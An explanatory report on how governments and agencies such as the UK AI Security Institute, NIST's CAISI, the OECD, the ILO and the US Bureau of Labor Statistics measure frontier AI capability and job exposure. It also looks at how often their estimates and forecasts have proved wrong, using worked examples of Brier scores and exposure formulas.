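# How governments measure the capability of frontier AI, and how often they are wrong

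## What governments measure and what counts as an error

Governments measure frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, because some of their decisions depend on what those models can do, such as whether to warn hospitals about a new kind of cyber attack or how to plan for lost jobs. Officials have four main methods: scoring lists of job tasks, polling experts, counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model (its training compute), and running structured tests on the model itself (evaluations). These methods measure different things, and much of the confusion in official statements about AI comes from treating one kind of measurement as if it were another.

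### Who does the measuring

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, describes itself as a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It tests leading models before and after release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists AISI's subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, influence on people, and safeguards (the measures that stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on defence against attacks and consults with AISI on its cyber tests.

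The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a plan that NIST (2025) set out that June. In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, a name that includes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

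The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, works mainly from expert ratings and labour statistics. Several other countries have their own institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of a common network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

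### Four quantities

An official might want to know at least four things about a model that reads computer code and finds flaws an attacker could use to break in.

One is its capability, meaning what the model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, whether or not anybody uses it that way. If testers give the model 100 programs, each with one known flaw, and it finds 60, they have measured a narrow part of its capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against conflating finding a flaw with exploiting it, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the tests included a benchmark on which the model is given the flaw and has to build the attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A model could do well on that benchmark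 and still be poor at finding flaws.

Capability also differs from what the public can get out of the product. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run. The range is a simulated computer network for testing whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off and warned that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them. The institutes have not settled whether to test a model alone or the whole system around it, and Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems.

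Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, according to a scoring rule. A professional security tester reads code, but also interviews clients, agrees on what is off limits and writes reports. If the job has ten tasks and the scorer decides that the flaw-finding model could speed up four, the exposure is 40%. That number doesn't measure whether an employer will buy the model or whether the tester will work faster with it.

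In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment by their organisation, METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capability. Experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer over their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, although most scoring rules would have marked their work as highly exposed to AI. The 20% figure is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, and METR has had trouble replacing it. In a follow-up begun in August 2025, so many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI that Becker and colleagues consider the new data unreliable and think it probably understates how much AI helps.

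Governments also measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. Security officials are concerned with uplift for malicious users. Suppose 20 novices attack a practice network with only the internet, and 2 get in. Another 20 also have the flaw-finding model, and 7 get in. The uplift is 25 percentage points for novices against that network. For expert hackers it might be close to zero, because they would have found the flaw anyway, or very large if the model lets one expert attack a hundred companies at once. Saying only that a model "provides uplift" therefore leaves out how much, for whom and at what task. Official methods for measuring uplift are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a first public draft, open for comment until February 2027.

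Finally, an official may want to know what will happen by a certain date, for instance whether criminals will use a flaw that the model found to shut down a hospital before the end of 2027. That depends on capability and uplift, but also on the criminals' interest in hospitals, how quickly hospitals install updates, and whether the software's maker ran the same model first and fixed the flaw.

Officials do conflate these quantities. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a September 2025 press release about a Chinese developer, reports results on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. The release also reports what the models cost, how easily an attacker can hijack them, and how fast downloads have grown. In it, the Commerce Secretary, Howard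 Lutnick, concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results are relevant to that conclusion, but the coding and cyber scores hardly are. If anything, a model that is worse at cyber tasks is less dangerous in an attacker's hands.

In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI has since asked for comments on draft guidance for testers. One of the central recommendations, Executive Gov reported, is to write down at the start what the test is supposed to measure and how people will use the result. The French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators with limited resources also ask which results would change the next step.

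### Three kinds of error

An agency can measure a model's current capability wrongly. If the flaw-finding model finds 60 of 100 flaws with a plain prompt, but 85 when testers give it a debugger and a larger computing budget, an agency that reports 60 has understated its capability. Raising the result from 60 to 85 is an example of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capability in a test.

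A test can also be too easy. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, "mostly saturates" the benchmarks the company had relied on to measure how well models find and exploit flaws. AISI tested the same model and concluded that, as capabilities improve, practice networks without defences will no longer be hard enough to tell the strongest models apart. At that point a score shows only the minimum a model can do. *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, from Help Net Security, quoted AISI's researchers as unable to "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. An agency that leaves a question open has made no error, but it has given officials less to act on. AISI then built harder practice networks, and Zero Energy, the one that the two OpenAI models solved, has stronger security controls and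 no deliberately planted way in.

An agency can measure today's capability correctly and project its growth wrongly. AISI tracks cyber capability partly through the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, in The Decoder, reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. If the time horizon is one hour today, an eight-month doubling time would raise it to 2.8 hours after one year and 8 hours after two, while a 4.7-month doubling time would raise it to 5.9 hours and about 34 hours.

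An agency can also get the capability and the trend right and still misjudge the real-world effect. The flaw-finding model is as useful to people who maintain software as to those who attack it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected industry partners and open-source developers so that they could start repairing important systems before similar models spread. It expected defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". Tests on a simulated network can't establish whether successful attacks will increase or decrease, because that depends on who gets the model first and how quickly they patch.

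### Misses, false alarms and lead time

An agency makes a miss when it judges that a model lacks a capability it has, and a false alarm when it judges that a model has a capability it lacks. Suppose an agency tests ten models, four of which can find serious flaws. If it clears one of those four and flags one of the other six, its miss rate is 1 in 4 and its false-alarm rate is 1 in 6. If it lowers the score at which it flags a model, it will probably miss fewer dangerous models and flag more harmless ones, so the right threshold depends partly on how much harm would come from acting on each kind of error.

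Misses are harder to discover than false alarms. If a model breaks into a realistic network it has never seen before, it has the capability. If it fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

Even a correct warning can come too late. Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment the capability can cause harm. If AISI warns about the flaw-finding model on 1 March and criminals can first get hold of it on 1 July, defenders have four months. If AISI sees the model only on the day of its release, they may have none. Lead time therefore depends on early access to models, and AISI's access is fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models. It also reports that in September 2026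 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but a delay of that length could use up much of the lead time if there are only a few weeks of it.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts that give a probability have to be judged differently, because a single outcome doesn't make "70% likely" simply right or wrong. They can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an agency is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely will happen. Checking this with any confidence takes dozens of forecasts.

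The usual way to put a number on a set of forecasts is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in forecast i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Here are three invented forecasts about the flaw-finding model, all due by the end of the same year.

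| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds a serious new flaw in a major web browser | 0.9 | 1 (happened) | 0.01 |
| Criminals use a flaw it found to shut down a hospital | 0.6 | 0 (did not happen) | 0.36 |
| A freely downloadable model matches its score | 0.2 | 1 (happened) | 0.64 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.01, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.34. That is worse than the 0.25 an agency that knew nothing would have scored by answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the downloadable model, which the agency had called unlikely. If it had said 50% for that model, its score would have been 0.21.

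The error is squared so that officials minimize their expected penalty by announcing the probability they actually believe. An official who believes an event is 70% likely and announces probability p should expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Announcing 100% to sound decisive raises the expected penalty to 0.30, and announcing 50% to avoid blame raises it to 0.25.

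Most official statements about AI can't be scored this way, because nobody can fill in the columns of the table. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says in its summary line that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That may be sound advice for a company's board, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it names no event, date or probability. A missing date does the most harm. If an agency predicts that criminals will "eventually" use AI to shut down a hospital, no number of years without such an attack can prove it wrong. Words like "likely" cause a milder problem, because readers can interpret them differently. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, and the event happens, the first will record a squared gap of 0.20 and the second 0.01 for the same sentence.

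The error rate of a government's AI assessments depends on which statements are counted, and that choice can affect the figure more than the agency's skill does. Suppose an agency gives 50 verdicts on whether various models can find serious flaws, and 45 of them concern old, weak models that nobody was worried about. If two verdicts are wrong, both among the five hard cases, the error rate is 4% when all 50 are counted and 40% when only the hard cases are. Any figure for how often older government technology forecasts failed also depends on which forecasts are counted.

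Outsiders can also count only what an agency publishes. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Some secrecy is better justified. The Canadian institute argues for openness about a test's aims and methods, but it would still have evaluators withhold hazardous chemical, biological and cyber datasets.

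An honest count of the errors in AISI's doubling times depends on whether each published figure is treated as a forecast. If it is, AISI was wrong twice in a row, both times by predicting growth that was too slow. But a fitted trend strictly describes only past growth, and read that way, the figures contain no errors.

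## Exposure studies: counting the job tasks AI could do

Exposure scores, too, can be mistaken for forecasts. When the OECD published a new exposure measure in 2026, it stressed that the measure does not predict automation or job loss, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. But InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) said the measure identified the workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk". The scores are also less reliable as measurements than they look, because one way of counting tasks can give a result several times higher than another.

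### From a task list to a percentage

Many of these studies start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation by its tasks and the abilities it requires. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team led from OpenAI, used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. One task of casino cashiers, for example, is to cash checks and process credit card advances. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* as a central input to the debate on the future of work.

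Raters put each task into one of three classes. A task is directly exposed if a language model, used through an interface like ChatGPT, could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. It is exposed with software if the model alone could not do that but programs built on top of it could. Every other task is unexposed. The raters had to base their ratings on the models that the public could use in early 2023, before GPT-4.

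The main score for an occupation is then

exposure = (directly exposed tasks + 0.5 × tasks exposed with software) / all tasks

A job with ten tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four are exposed with software, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The four tasks count half to reflect the extra investment needed to build the software. Eloundou and colleagues set this weight by convention and did not estimate it from data.

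O\*NET also marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and core tasks get double weight. If the three directly exposed tasks in the example are supplemental and the other seven are core, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.41.

Researchers calculate a country's average exposure by weighting each occupation's score by its employment. Suppose a town has 300 people in the ten-task job, which scores 0.5, and 700 in a job that scores 0.1. The average exposure is 0.22. Researchers can also report the share of workers whose job scores at least 0.5, which here is 30%. If a rater then reclassifies one task from "exposed with software" to "unexposed", the ten-task job's score drops to 0.45. The average falls only slightly, to 0.205, but the share of workers whose job scores at least 0.5 falls from 30% to zero.

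Eloundou and colleagues' best-known results are that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use a half weight for the software class. With the human raters' labels, the results are very different if that class gets no weight or full weight.

| Weight on tasks that need software | Score of the ten-task job | Average US occupation | US workers with half or more of their tasks exposed |
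|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 49% |

The labels are also unreliable. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the rule alongside the human raters, and on the half-weight measure the two agreed on about 66% of tasks. They agreed much more on whole occupations, presumably because errors on single tasks partly cancel out. The human raters were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew the models well but knew little about most of the occupations. Eloundou and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, and add that the analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks does not validly represent how people do their jobs.

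### Why one study found 47% and another 9%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) made the most famous estimate in this literature, that about 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, 1 for automatable and 0 for not. emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017) quotes them as saying that they did this "subjectively". They then described all 702 occupations in their data by nine O\*NET variables for things that computers found hard, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They used the 70 labels to train a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar profiles, and used it to estimate every occupation's probability of being automatable. They classed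 occupations below 30% as low risk and those above 70% as high risk, according to American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*. The 47% figure is the share of workers in occupations above 70%, so it includes everyone in an occupation at 71% and no one in an occupation at 69%.

Osborne has described how they tested the classifier by randomly splitting the 70 occupations in half 100 times, each time training it on one half and having it predict the labels of the other. A good result shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine variables, but not that they are correct, because the test uses no data on actual outcomes.

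Three years later, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) put far fewer jobs at high risk, an average of 9% across 21 OECD countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The paper started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and kept their 70% threshold for high risk, but it estimated the risk for individual workers instead of whole occupations.

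Arntz and colleagues used an OECD survey of adult skills, which asks people what they do at work. They matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the American respondents, estimated how the probabilities varied with the tasks people reported, and used the result to predict a risk for each worker in each country. For example, if Frey and Osborne gave an occupation of 1,000 bookkeepers a 95% probability of automation, all 1,000 would count as high risk. But if the survey showed that 800 of them also advise clients or train colleagues, tasks associated with lower risk, the predictions for those 800 might fall below the 70% threshold, leaving only 200 at high risk. Arntz and colleagues argue that occupations labelled high risk often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate, so treating the whole occupation as automatable may overestimate the risk.

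That is a good argument, but it probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Predictions fitted to survey answers tend to bunch towards the middle of the scale, and with a cut-off as high as 70%, bunching alone will lower the count. The 9% also relies on the same 70 hand labels as the 47%, so it isn't independent evidence of what computers could do in 2013. The OECD has since used figures well above 9%. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2026) cites its estimate that occupations at the highest risk of automation make up 27% of employment in OECD countries.

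Exposure scores produced since language models appeared depend just as heavily on study design. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and others gave the 2023 scoring rule to three newer models (ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) re-scored almost 17,000 O\*NET tasks with seven models, which put 12% to 24% of tasks in the "needs software" class, compared with 41% in the original. Its adjusted index is higher than the 2023 scores if only direct exposure counts, but lower if tasks that need software get a weight of at least a quarter, and nobody has measured what that weight should be.

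Exposure measures agree more on rankings than on levels. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) computed national exposure with scores from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, and again with those of Eloundou and colleagues. The two sets of national scores correlated at 0.954. Much of this agreement may simply reflect the fact that language models can't do physical work. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), a new exposure measure correlates with that of Eloundou and colleagues at about 0.92 across all tasks, but only at about 0.4 after a screen removes physical tasks. Officials can therefore trust these scores to separate office jobs from construction work, but much less to show which office jobs AI will affect most.

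### The official versions

The UK's Department for Education scored abilities instead of tasks. The Department for Education's *The impact of AI on UK jobs and training* (2023) adapted a method by the American researchers Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. It takes ten applications of AI, such as translation, image recognition and playing video games, and the 52 abilities by which O\*NET describes occupations. Gig workers had judged how closely each application relates to each ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up the ten judgements and rescaling gives each ability j an exposure Aⱼ. The score of occupation k is then an average over its abilities:

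scoreₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

L is the level of the ability that the job requires, and I is the ability's importance to the job. Suppose there were only two abilities, written expression with an exposure of 0.8 and stamina with an exposure of 0.1. A solicitor whose weights are 90% writing and 10% stamina would score 0.73, and a roofer whose weights are 20% writing and 80% stamina would score 0.24.

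Management consultants came top of the department's list, and roofers and steel erectors were near the bottom. When the department counted language modelling alone, telephone salespeople came first and market and street traders fifth, which suggests some caution about the details. The department also advised caution, and presented the scores as a ranking with no claim about how many jobs would change. A deeper limit is that the formula doesn't measure how capable AI is. The gig workers judged whether an application is *related* to an ability, and the weights describe the job, so the scores would stay the same even if AI became ten times better at translation.

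More than two years later, the UK government used a figure based on the same family of scores. Its *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) reports that around 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, against about 60% in the US. The estimate comes from the International Monetary Fund, which took its exposure index from a 2021 paper by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The IMF added a judgement about whether society would let AI work unsupervised in each job, and on that basis roughly half of the exposed workers are in jobs where AI is more likely to help than to replace them. The assessment acknowledges that nobody has extensively validated such indices against real outcomes. PoliticsHome quotes the employment minister, Diana Johnson, saying in a written answer that the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no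 current assessment" of AI's potential effect on employment.

The ILO's first index, published in 2023, used GPT-4 to score the tasks in the international list of occupations. It estimated that 5.5% of employment in rich countries, and 0.4% in poor ones, was in jobs with high potential for automation. The 2025 version relied much more on human judgment. It used nearly 30,000 tasks from Polish data and more than 50,000 human assessments, according to Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*. Aix-Marseille University says the researchers held a survey and several rounds of expert discussion, then built an AI assistant to predict scores for the international list. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* states the main result in its title, and adds that AI is more likely to transform these jobs than to replace the people in them.

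The ILO sorts exposed jobs into four levels, and only 3.3% of workers are in the highest (Párraga Pérez, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*). The figure is 4.7% for women, because more of them do clerical work. The share of jobs at any of the four levels is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, according to eTrade for all. The Greater London Authority (2026) applied the ILO's method to London in April 2026.

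In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released its own scheme, which sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. It combines five outside sources, TechInformed reports. Three are theoretical and compare AI's abilities with what occupations require, and two record what people used Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The top category contains 206 occupations. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) says that a category is relative to other occupations and does not forecast productivity, adoption or the replacement of workers. It adds that the three theoretical sources assume AI from "no later than mid-2023", so they were more than three years behind the technology at release.

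*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares what each occupation requires in nine domains with the OECD's expert ratings of current AI, and reports the gap between the two. Office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap. The OECD can update the ratings to keep the measure current.

Exposure scores can also be checked by having people do the tasks. In a pilot described in AISI's *AI and the future of work*, 500 people each did one of four tasks based on common O\*NET work activities, and a random half had access to a language model released in early 2025. Those with the model scored 25% higher on average but did not finish significantly faster. The model saved time in only one task, interpreting information for others, where it saved 42%. So none of the four tasks clearly met Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 test of halving the time, even with a model two years newer than the ones their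 raters had in mind. But the model improved quality by over 20% in two tasks where it saved no time, a benefit that test does not count. AISI calls the results preliminary because the sample was small.

Direct measurements of performance also depend on how the test is designed. In late 2025, according to the UK assessment, experts judged the best model's work to be at least as good as a professional's on nearly half of more than 1,300 well-specified tasks. At about the same time, AI agents completed only 2.5% of the whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index acceptably, according to Lund and colleagues. Both figures are now out of date, but they described the same generation of models.

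### What happened to the jobs

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs to 2033. The first decade brought nothing like the loss of 47% of jobs that many readers expected. Total US employment grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026). The ranking of jobs by risk was more accurate. In 2021 two OECD economists, Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, compared a later refinement of the Frey and Osborne scores with employment in 21 countries since 2012. Employment had grown by 6% in jobs at high risk of automation and by 18% in jobs at low risk. The scores would have given officials some help in deciding which workers might need retraining, though budgeting for mass unemployment would have been a bad mistake.

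BLS has a longer record that is easier to check, because every year it publishes numerical projections for ten years ahead. It also evaluates them itself. Veneri (1997) found that its projections for 1995 got the direction of change right for all nine major occupation groups but were too low for six. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that BLS had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

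BLS correctly projected the direction of employment change 82% of the time for 2004–14 and 86% of the time for 2014–24, according to its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for each decade. The 2014–24 result is less impressive than it sounds, because employment grew in 18 of the 22 major groups, and a forecaster who predicted growth everywhere would have been right about 82% of them. BLS also projected average growth of 6.5% for that decade, but the actual figure was 12.9%, partly because the economy recovered strongly from the 2008 recession and the pandemic.

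BLS compares its projections with a naive model that assumes every occupation will keep its share of total employment. Across the 22 occupational groups, the errors in those shares add up to 9.6 percentage points for BLS and 11.5 for the naive model. Across detailed occupations the gap is smaller, at 19.6 against 21.1. BLS had clearly smaller errors than the naive model for office support and factory production, where technology was changing the work. But it still failed to predict most of the shift in employment between occupations.

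Heppner (2025) writes in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* that BLS often gets the direction of shifts in employment right but underestimates their size, historically by a factor of two to three. BLS projected 23% growth for data scientists, and the number grew by 553%. It expected retail sales jobs to hold steady, and they declined.

The latest BLS projections can differ widely for occupations in the same exposure category. TechInformed notes that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the very high category, yet BLS projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5% by 2035 and employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%. It projects a 4% fall in office and administrative jobs as a whole. If past errors are a guide, the direction is probably right but the size is probably too small.

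Researchers disagree about how highly exposed workers have fared since ChatGPT's release, and the UK assessment sets out much of the evidence on each side. An American study of payroll data found that employment of early-career workers fell by 13% in highly exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew in less exposed ones. In Britain, the consultancy McKinsey found that job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, compared with 21% in the least exposed. Another British study found a smaller effect on adverts, which wore off after about 20 months.

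By contrast, the Yale Budget Lab found that the share of American workers in exposed occupations had stayed stable for 33 months. A study of Danish records found no measurable effect on the earnings or hours of people who used AI, even those who used it every day. The Yale researchers also suggest that higher interest rates, rather than AI, may explain the fall in hiring. Rates began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and hit technology, finance and professional services hardest, which have the most exposed jobs.

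Some of this conflict is only apparent, because the studies count different things. If firms stop hiring graduates but keep everyone else, job adverts and youth employment fall while total employment hardly changes. That would also fit Serôdio's *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, which finds that employment in Britain's most exposed occupations has grown by 5% to 10% since ChatGPT appeared, depending on the measure of exposure. In the US, Smith's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) finds that men's employment in the most exposed occupations has grown faster than women's, mostly because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

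AI might also affect pay before it affects jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 American occupations before and after 2023. They measured AI use from records of what people do with Claude instead of relying on a theoretical score. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations with high use, and the loss fell mainly on the worst-paid.

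Not all the findings can be reconciled this way. Lund and colleagues report a study in which Dominski and Lee updated exposure scores as models improved. Each ten-point rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points by early 2025. An effect that large should be visible in the Yale and British totals, but it isn't. The safest reading is that AI had not reduced total employment in exposed occupations by much up to 2025, but may well have reduced hiring of young people into them. Officials can't infer much about 2027 from either finding, because most of the data predate the current generation of AI agents.

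The scores themselves may be part of the problem. Lund and colleagues also describe work by Frank and others, who compared a decade of exposure measures and found that they correlated weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. No single measure predicted the risk of unemployment well. A weighted combination of several explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. That is useful, but the researchers chose the weights to favour the most informative scores, and fixing them in advance would be a harder test.

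### Exposure and dangerous capabilities

This record doesn't show that exposure scores give good warning of dangerous capabilities. O\*NET lists only lawful occupations, so raters don't score the tasks of a ransomware gang. But some of those tasks overlap with lawful ones, since attackers and professional security testers both look for flaws in software. High exposure among security testers or laboratory technicians could therefore suggest where an agency should test models directly.

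It could not replace the test, because averaging across tasks hides the change an agency would be looking for. Suppose the ten-task job from the beginning is a security tester's, and a new model can now turn a known flaw into a working attack. If that was one of the three unexposed tasks, the job's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If raters had already put it among the tasks that need software, the score rises to 0.55. If they had already marked it as directly exposed, because an older model could halve the time it took, the score doesn't change. But a security official needs to know whether a model saves an expert half a day or does the whole job for a novice. Relative measures such as the BLS categories show even less, because no occupation would change category if a new model sped them all up equally.

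In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations which rely heavily on science and critical thinking tended to have lower exposure scores. That finding could have falsely reassured an official worried about AI's help with biological weapons. The scores recorded raters' opinions about early chatbots, and nobody had tested what a model could do in a laboratory.

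## Asking experts: ratings, surveys and commissioned reviews

Exposure scores already depend on opinion, since somebody has to decide whether AI can do each task. Officials can also ask AI researchers directly. They have had experts rate AI against a test written for people, and they can consult surveys in which experts forecast scores and dates. They have also commissioned a panel to write an agreed review. Experts can judge abilities that no test covers yet, but they have often disagreed about what the questions meant, and most of those who forecast AI's progress over the past two years underestimated it.

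### Rating AI on a test for adults

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, tests literacy and numeracy with questions from work and everyday life. In 2016 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer each question. It repeated the exercise in 2021 with a panel of 11, six of them from the first round. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (OECD, 2023) compares the results.

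The scores are the experts' opinions about a hypothetical system, one that a research team could build with a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. In 2021 the experts rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions on a scale from 0% (AI cannot do it) to 100% (AI can do it), with 50% meaning "maybe". The OECD counted ratings of 75% and 100% as a yes, 0% and 25% as a no, and left out the maybes. A question counted as solvable if more than half of the remaining experts said yes, and AI's score was the share of solvable questions.

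This rule can turn a narrow majority into a firm result. If 15 experts rate ten questions and split 8 to 7 in favour of AI on every one, AI scores 100%. If one of the eight switches sides on every question, AI scores zero. Something similar happened in numeracy, where the OECD acknowledges that a single vote often decided the outcome.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score, 2016 | 55% | about 80% |
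| AI's score, 2021 | 80% | 66% |
| Average size of the majority, 2021 | 78% | 62% |
| Questions on which two-thirds agreed, 2021 | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| 2016 projection for 2026, hardest questions only | 80% | 40% |
| 2021 projection for 2026, whole test | 100% | 100% |

The rise in literacy is plausible, because large language models arrived between the two rounds. The fall in numeracy is implausible, and the OECD doesn't believe it either. The main problem was that some experts pictured a narrow program for each type of question, while others pictured one system that could handle any similar problem, including problems outside the test. Five experts gave AI average numeracy ratings of 20% or less, and four gave it 80% or more. Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, rated AI at 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021, and explained that he had assumed a more general system the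 second time.

The results also depended on who was on the panel. In the full panels' ratings, AI got worse at numeracy between the two rounds, but among the six experts who took part in both, its score on numeracy questions of upper-middle difficulty rose from 54% to 93%.

The OECD had tried to prevent scattered ratings by using a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the group answered and can then revise. The 11 experts discussed the results for four hours, but none changed a rating. The OECD then recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning and gave them clearer instructions, but their ratings were scattered too.

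The specialists' discussion was more informative than their ratings. In September 2022, three of them thought AI was close to solving the numeracy test and that a year's work would probably be enough. The fourth gave low ratings because AI couldn't solve it yet, but agreed that it probably would within a year. An official who saw only the ratings would have missed this shared forecast of rapid progress.

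It is harder to say whether the choice of experts biased the results. Social scientists and other computer scientists recommended the original members, who then suggested most of the newcomers, so the panel could easily have reflected the views of one circle. Several members worked on knowledge representation and commonsense reasoning, older branches of AI that language models have largely overtaken. Two of them, Anthony Cohn and Kenneth Forbus, were among the most optimistic raters, although people in those fields might be expected to be sceptical.

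The projections for 2026 can now be roughly compared with events. Three members of the 2016 panel expected AI to solve only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by then, which was far too low. By September 2026, models scored 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The 2021 panel's projection of 100% looks about right, though a high score in advanced mathematics doesn't prove that a model can answer every PIAAC question. The one the experts thought hardest for AI asks people to count packaged bottles in an image.

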